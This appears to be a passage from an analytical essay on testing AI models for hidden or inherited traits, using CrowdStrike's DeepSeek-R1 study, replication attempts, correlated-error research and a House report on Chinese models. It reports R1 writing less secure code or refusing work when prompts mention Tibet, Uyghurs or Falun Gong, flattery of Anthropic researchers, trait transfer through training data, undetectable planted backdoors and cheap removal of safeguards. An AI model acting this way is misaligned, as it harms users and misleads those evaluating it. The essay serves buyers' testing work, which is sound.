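Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. In the independent replication of the Gemini experiments, a Qwen model denied many documented facts about Tiananmen Square. Airbnb's versions may do the same, but a guest who wants a refund is unlikely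 to ask about that. If nobody does, the slant harms no guest, and Airbnb would gain little by measuring it.

Tests on real work are also the most relevant evidence a customer can get. A benchmark result may not hold in the customer's product, because traits can appear or vanish when the system prompt, language or copy of the model changes. A test inside the finished product avoids that problem.

Suppose a company can afford 3,000 runs. If it divides them among 100 possible traits that each need their own prompts, every trait gets 30 runs, and 30 runs that don't show the trait rule out only rates above about 10 per cent. If it instead spends all 3,000 on the tasks it uses the model for and sees no failures, it can rule out a failure rate above about 0.1 per cent on those tasks, whatever trait might have caused the failures, as long as it would recognise a failure.

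Egan and colleagues defend STIFLE by arguing that a trait passed on unevenly is little threat. The same argument supports testing a model only on the cases that matter to its user. If the traits worth worrying about show up whatever the student is doing, a dangerous trait will show up in the user's own tasks too.

The argument works for a trait that appears rarely and at random, but less well for one that appears every time in a single narrow situation. One of Nief and colleagues' student models named wolves almost every time under one system prompt and almost never under another, and one of the AuditBench models flattered only researchers from Anthropic. Suppose a support assistant has a trait that appears only in one kind of conversation, which makes up 1 in 1,000, and appears there every time. The overall rate is only 0.1 per cent, but at 80,000 conversations a day that means 80 failures,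 all affecting the same sort of customer, whom the assistant fails every time.

However, testing a model only on one's own work can still be enough when a trait appears only in narrow situations. A company can ignore the trait if its customers never enter those situations, and the trait will show up in testing if they often do. The testing can miss a trait that matters if the company doesn't know which situations its work includes, or if the work changes.

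### When the use changes

How far a clean test carries over to a new use depends on how much the mix of inputs shifts. Sort the inputs into kinds. Let pᵢ be the share of the tests that kind i makes up, qᵢ its share of actual use, and rᵢ the rate at which the model fails on it. Suppose the tests show that the overall failure rate is at most ε, and that no kind is more than w times as common in use as it was in the tests, so that qᵢ ≤ wpᵢ for every i. Then

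failure rate in use = Σ qᵢrᵢ ≤ w Σ pᵢrᵢ ≤ wε

Suppose a travel company's assistant has passed all 3,000 of its tests, so ε is about 0.1 per cent. Questions about local history made up 0.1 per cent of those tests. The company then adds a sightseeing guide to the assistant, and history questions grow to 5 per cent of use. This makes w 50 and raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

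The bound is that high because the tests might have included no history questions. Such questions make up 0.1 per cent of the total, so 3,000 random tests contain three on average, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they contain none. A model that got every history question wrong would then still have passed.

The remedy is cheap if the company notices the change. A hundred clean runs on history questions alone would limit the failure rate on them to about 3 per cent. Since these questions are 5 per cent of use, they would add at most 0.15 percentage points to the overall rate. Together with the 0.1 per cent limit on everything else, that gives about 0.25 per cent. (The confidence in the total is nearer 90 than 95 per cent, because either limit could be wrong.)

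If a kind of input was absent from the tests, pᵢ is zero and no value of w satisfies the condition, so the clean runs give no bound. A company that tests only in English and then starts serving customers in Mandarin has learned nothing from its tests about the failure rate in Mandarin, unless it has some other reason to think the language makes no difference.

The calculation also assumes that the model fails at the same rate on a given kind of input in the tests and in use. A new system prompt or a quantised copy can change the failure rate in use, even when customers ask the same questions as before.

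A company may still depend on a model long after it has begun using it in ways the original tests didn't cover. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most of its other uses to a different model almost immediately.

### Details that should not matter

Sorting inputs into kinds is harder than it looks, because a detail irrelevant to the task can change what a model does. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment on such details by CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography, and varied only the system prompt, which told the model whom the code was for. Some versions of the prompt named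 a type of organisation, some added a place or a group, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs", and some left out one or both. CrowdStrike ran every task five times under each of 121 versions, and a judge model scored the code for vulnerability from 1 to 5.

Without these additions, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of runs. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 per cent. Mentions of the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. Sometimes it drew up a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable weights directly, so a filter on DeepSeek's website cannot explain the refusals.

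CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values may have given words like "Uyghurs" negative associations, which affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike acknowledges that this explanation is a guess.

The published evidence for the effect is fairly weak. If the baseline also comes from 250 runs, the 8.2-point rise for Tibet is about 2.2 standard errors, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Among 120 altered prompts, three or four would differ that much from the baseline by chance. The words with significant effects were ones the Party considers sensitive, which is better evidence because chance would not favour those words. But CrowdStrike's article gives the rate of vulnerable code for only one of the altered prompts, so readers cannot check how regular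 the pattern is. A person scored 85 of the replies to check the judge, which was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. But 85 is less than one reply per version of the prompt, too few to rule out that the judge rated code more harshly because it mentioned Tibet.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the forum user gersonkroiz describes four ways that he or she and a collaborator tried to reproduce the experiment's result. The first copied CrowdStrike's method with two of its trigger phrases and a control, on 20 tasks run five times each. The second asked the judge model a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw. The third looked at whether R1 became worse at programming in general. The fourth used 282 samples from an existing security benchmark, which grades code with a fixed program instead of a judge model. None showed a noticeable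 difference between the triggers and the control.

These results don't refute CrowdStrike's. By the formula for comparing two rates, reliably detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent takes about 410 runs per condition. With 100 runs, the first attempt had only slightly more than a one in four chance of detecting it. The judge also rated about 85 per cent of the code as vulnerable even without triggers, which left little room for an increase. One commenter doubted the judge's ratings but agreed with them after reading the code. gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that neither collaborator had a background in security. The effect is unconfirmed, and a careful replication with several hundred runs per trigger would be more useful than either study.

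Many irrelevant details in a prompt probably do no harm. *SecDrift* (2026) found that changing the industry named in the prompt made no consistent difference to vulnerabilities in the generated code. Vulnerability rates did differ between models, ranging from 11.6 to 16.1 per cent among those that reliably produced code. *SecDrift* recommends that organisations concentrate on evaluating models and worry less about tailoring prompts to each industry. But its prompts did not test politically sensitive subjects, so it does not settle whether CrowdStrike's triggers work.

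It is also plausible, but has not yet been shown, that models derived from R1 inherit this behaviour. CrowdStrike tested the 70-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek built on Llama. It reports that the findings carried over almost unchanged and that the student's biases were often more extreme, but gives no figures for the student. To show inheritance, CrowdStrike or someone else would have to publish the student's rates alongside those of the Llama model it started from, under the same prompts.

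If the effect is real, a company that sells a coding assistant would struggle to find it with ordinary tests. Suppose one request in 1,000 mentions a sensitive group or place, and the rate of vulnerable code on those requests rises by 8.2 percentage points. The overall rate would go from 19 per cent to 19.008 per cent, a change too small for any affordable test to detect. One piece of insecure code for a Tibetan customer would prove nothing either, because the model writes insecure code for everyone about a fifth of the time. The company would have to think of the trigger and compare otherwise identical requests with and without it. It can't work out the right comparison from its own customers' needs, because it doesn't know whom they will write code for.

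### Effects on other people

A model can do all of one company's work well and still cause harm elsewhere if its answers become training data for another model. Egan and colleagues give the example of a politically biased model that writes code or mathematical reasoning for a training set. The company may test the model and find every solution correct, yet a model trained on those solutions could acquire the bias.

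There is evidence for this worry. Tang and Yen's student models learned different attitudes to harming people from science and reasoning answers that were all correct. Transfer varies a lot between pairs of models, so a company that plans to train on a model's answers can't assume that a trait will or won't carry over. It has to test the trained student on subjects both inside and outside the training data.

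Many companies can also suffer the same failure at once. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models with four-option questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the wrong options. On another leaderboard of 349 models, with mostly ten-option questions, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

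Related models agreed more often. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement and sharing a base architecture added 7.6, with the models' accuracy and some other features held constant. (Two models can share an architecture, which is a design, without sharing any weights.) But accurate models also made similar mistakes when they had different developers and designs. Shared lineage is therefore only one of several causes of common failures, and buying models from two companies protects only partly against them.

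Suppose a company's main model and its backup each fail on 1 per cent of requests. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 request in 10,000. If the backup fails on half of the requests that the main model fails on, both fail on 1 in 200, which is 50 times as often. Testing each model separately gives a failure rate of 1 per cent in either case, so the company has to compare their answers request by request to find out how often both fail.

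Sometimes a model contributes to harm that no single company's test would detect. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm ranks the same applicants with a language model and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked one of the available models at random, around 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model and it ranked the applicants in the same order each time, 75 per cent would get none. Any one of these firms could find that its model met its own hiring needs and never learn that other firms had rejected the same people.

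### What a model's origin can tell a buyer

These shared effects are one reason buyers and governments care about a model's lineage as well as its performance. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and of the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. After a seven-month inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, they warned that a developer can adapt and rename a downloaded model, then sell products that behave like the original but show buyers no sign of its origin, and they gave Composer 2 as one example.

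The chairs are right that lineage is hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), their report puts Chinese models at 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 running each. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, so their purchasing records would not show which models they depended on. A buyer who doesn't know a model's ancestors can't look up what testers have already found in those ancestors.

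Origin alone doesn't show that a model has a defect, though, because a derivative need not behave like the original, as Perplexity's retraining of R1 showed. According to the House report, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu refused roughly 95 per cent of the requests its safeguards covered, but modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut that to between 3 and 6 per cent. The modified copy is more dangerous than its parent, so the parent's test results would badly mislead a buyer of the copy.

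Osmonbekov's results for GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese show that American models can be slanted too. According to the House report, US agencies have assessed that six leading Chinese developers distilled American models on an industrial scale. If so, those developers' models may have inherited traits from American models as well as Chinese ones.

One of the chairs' proposals is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product, so that buyers know what to test for. Another would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, whatever their test results. The ban is hard to justify by inherited traits alone, because buyers can test for many of them. It is easier to defend where a developer might have hidden something deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed theoretically that, under standard cryptographic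 assumptions, some planted behaviours cannot be found by any practical amount of querying. The harm a mistake could do also matters, and it is much greater in a power grid than in an assistant that summarises support calls.

### What a user with limited means can add

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding model thoroughly in the environment where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. That is a good start, and a few inexpensive additions cover much of what such tests miss.

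It takes almost no effort for the company to record the kinds of request in its tests, with a rough count of each. Every few months, it can compare this record with a sample of real requests and run about 100 new tests on any kind that is new or has become more common. It should also repeat some of the old tests whenever the provider changes the model or the company changes the system prompt.

Matched requests can reveal whether irrelevant details affect a model's results. The tester runs each of 200 ordinary tasks twice, changing only a name, a place or the customer's apparent employer, and then counts only the tasks on which the two results differ. If 20 tasks succeed in the original wording and fail in the altered one, and only 5 do the reverse, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time. A third version with a neutral change, such as a different but uncontroversial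 place, shows whether any change of wording would have had the same effect. The smallest difference the tester can detect depends on how much the results vary from run to run. If the two results on each task were independent, 200 tasks would reveal a rise like the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet only about half the time, but would reliably reveal a much larger one.

The American consultancy Booz Allen used a similar design on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that in May 2026 the consultancy ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models, including Kimi K2.5, and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, for comparison. It wrote the prompts as if they came from developers for an American defence contractor, a Chinese entity or a Russian defence contractor. It ran the Chinese models both through online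 services and on local machines, which could help to separate behaviour in the weights from the effects of a provider's filters. A small company could use a similar design with two personas and one unrelated model.

It is also worth asking the supplier which models a product descends from and which models wrote its training data. If the supplier answers, the buyer can look up the ancestors' known faults and write roughly 60 varied prompts for each fault that would matter. That gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing a trait that appears on 1 in 20 such prompts. If the ancestor is available, the buyer can run the same prompts on it to check that they can bring out the trait. If the supplier won't answer, the buyer can still test for faults common among models of the likely type.

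A judge model should preferably come from a different lineage than the model it grades. Kim and colleagues found that judges using their own answers as the answer key overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. A Qwen judge could overlook a slant in a product built on Qwen for the same reason. Unrelated models also share many errors, so a person should read a sample of the replies the judge passed.

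A company with many models does not need to run all the extra tests on each one. DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, so a fault discovered late in one of those would do it relatively little harm. The tests are most useful for a model that would take months to remove, and for any model whose answers will be used to train another.
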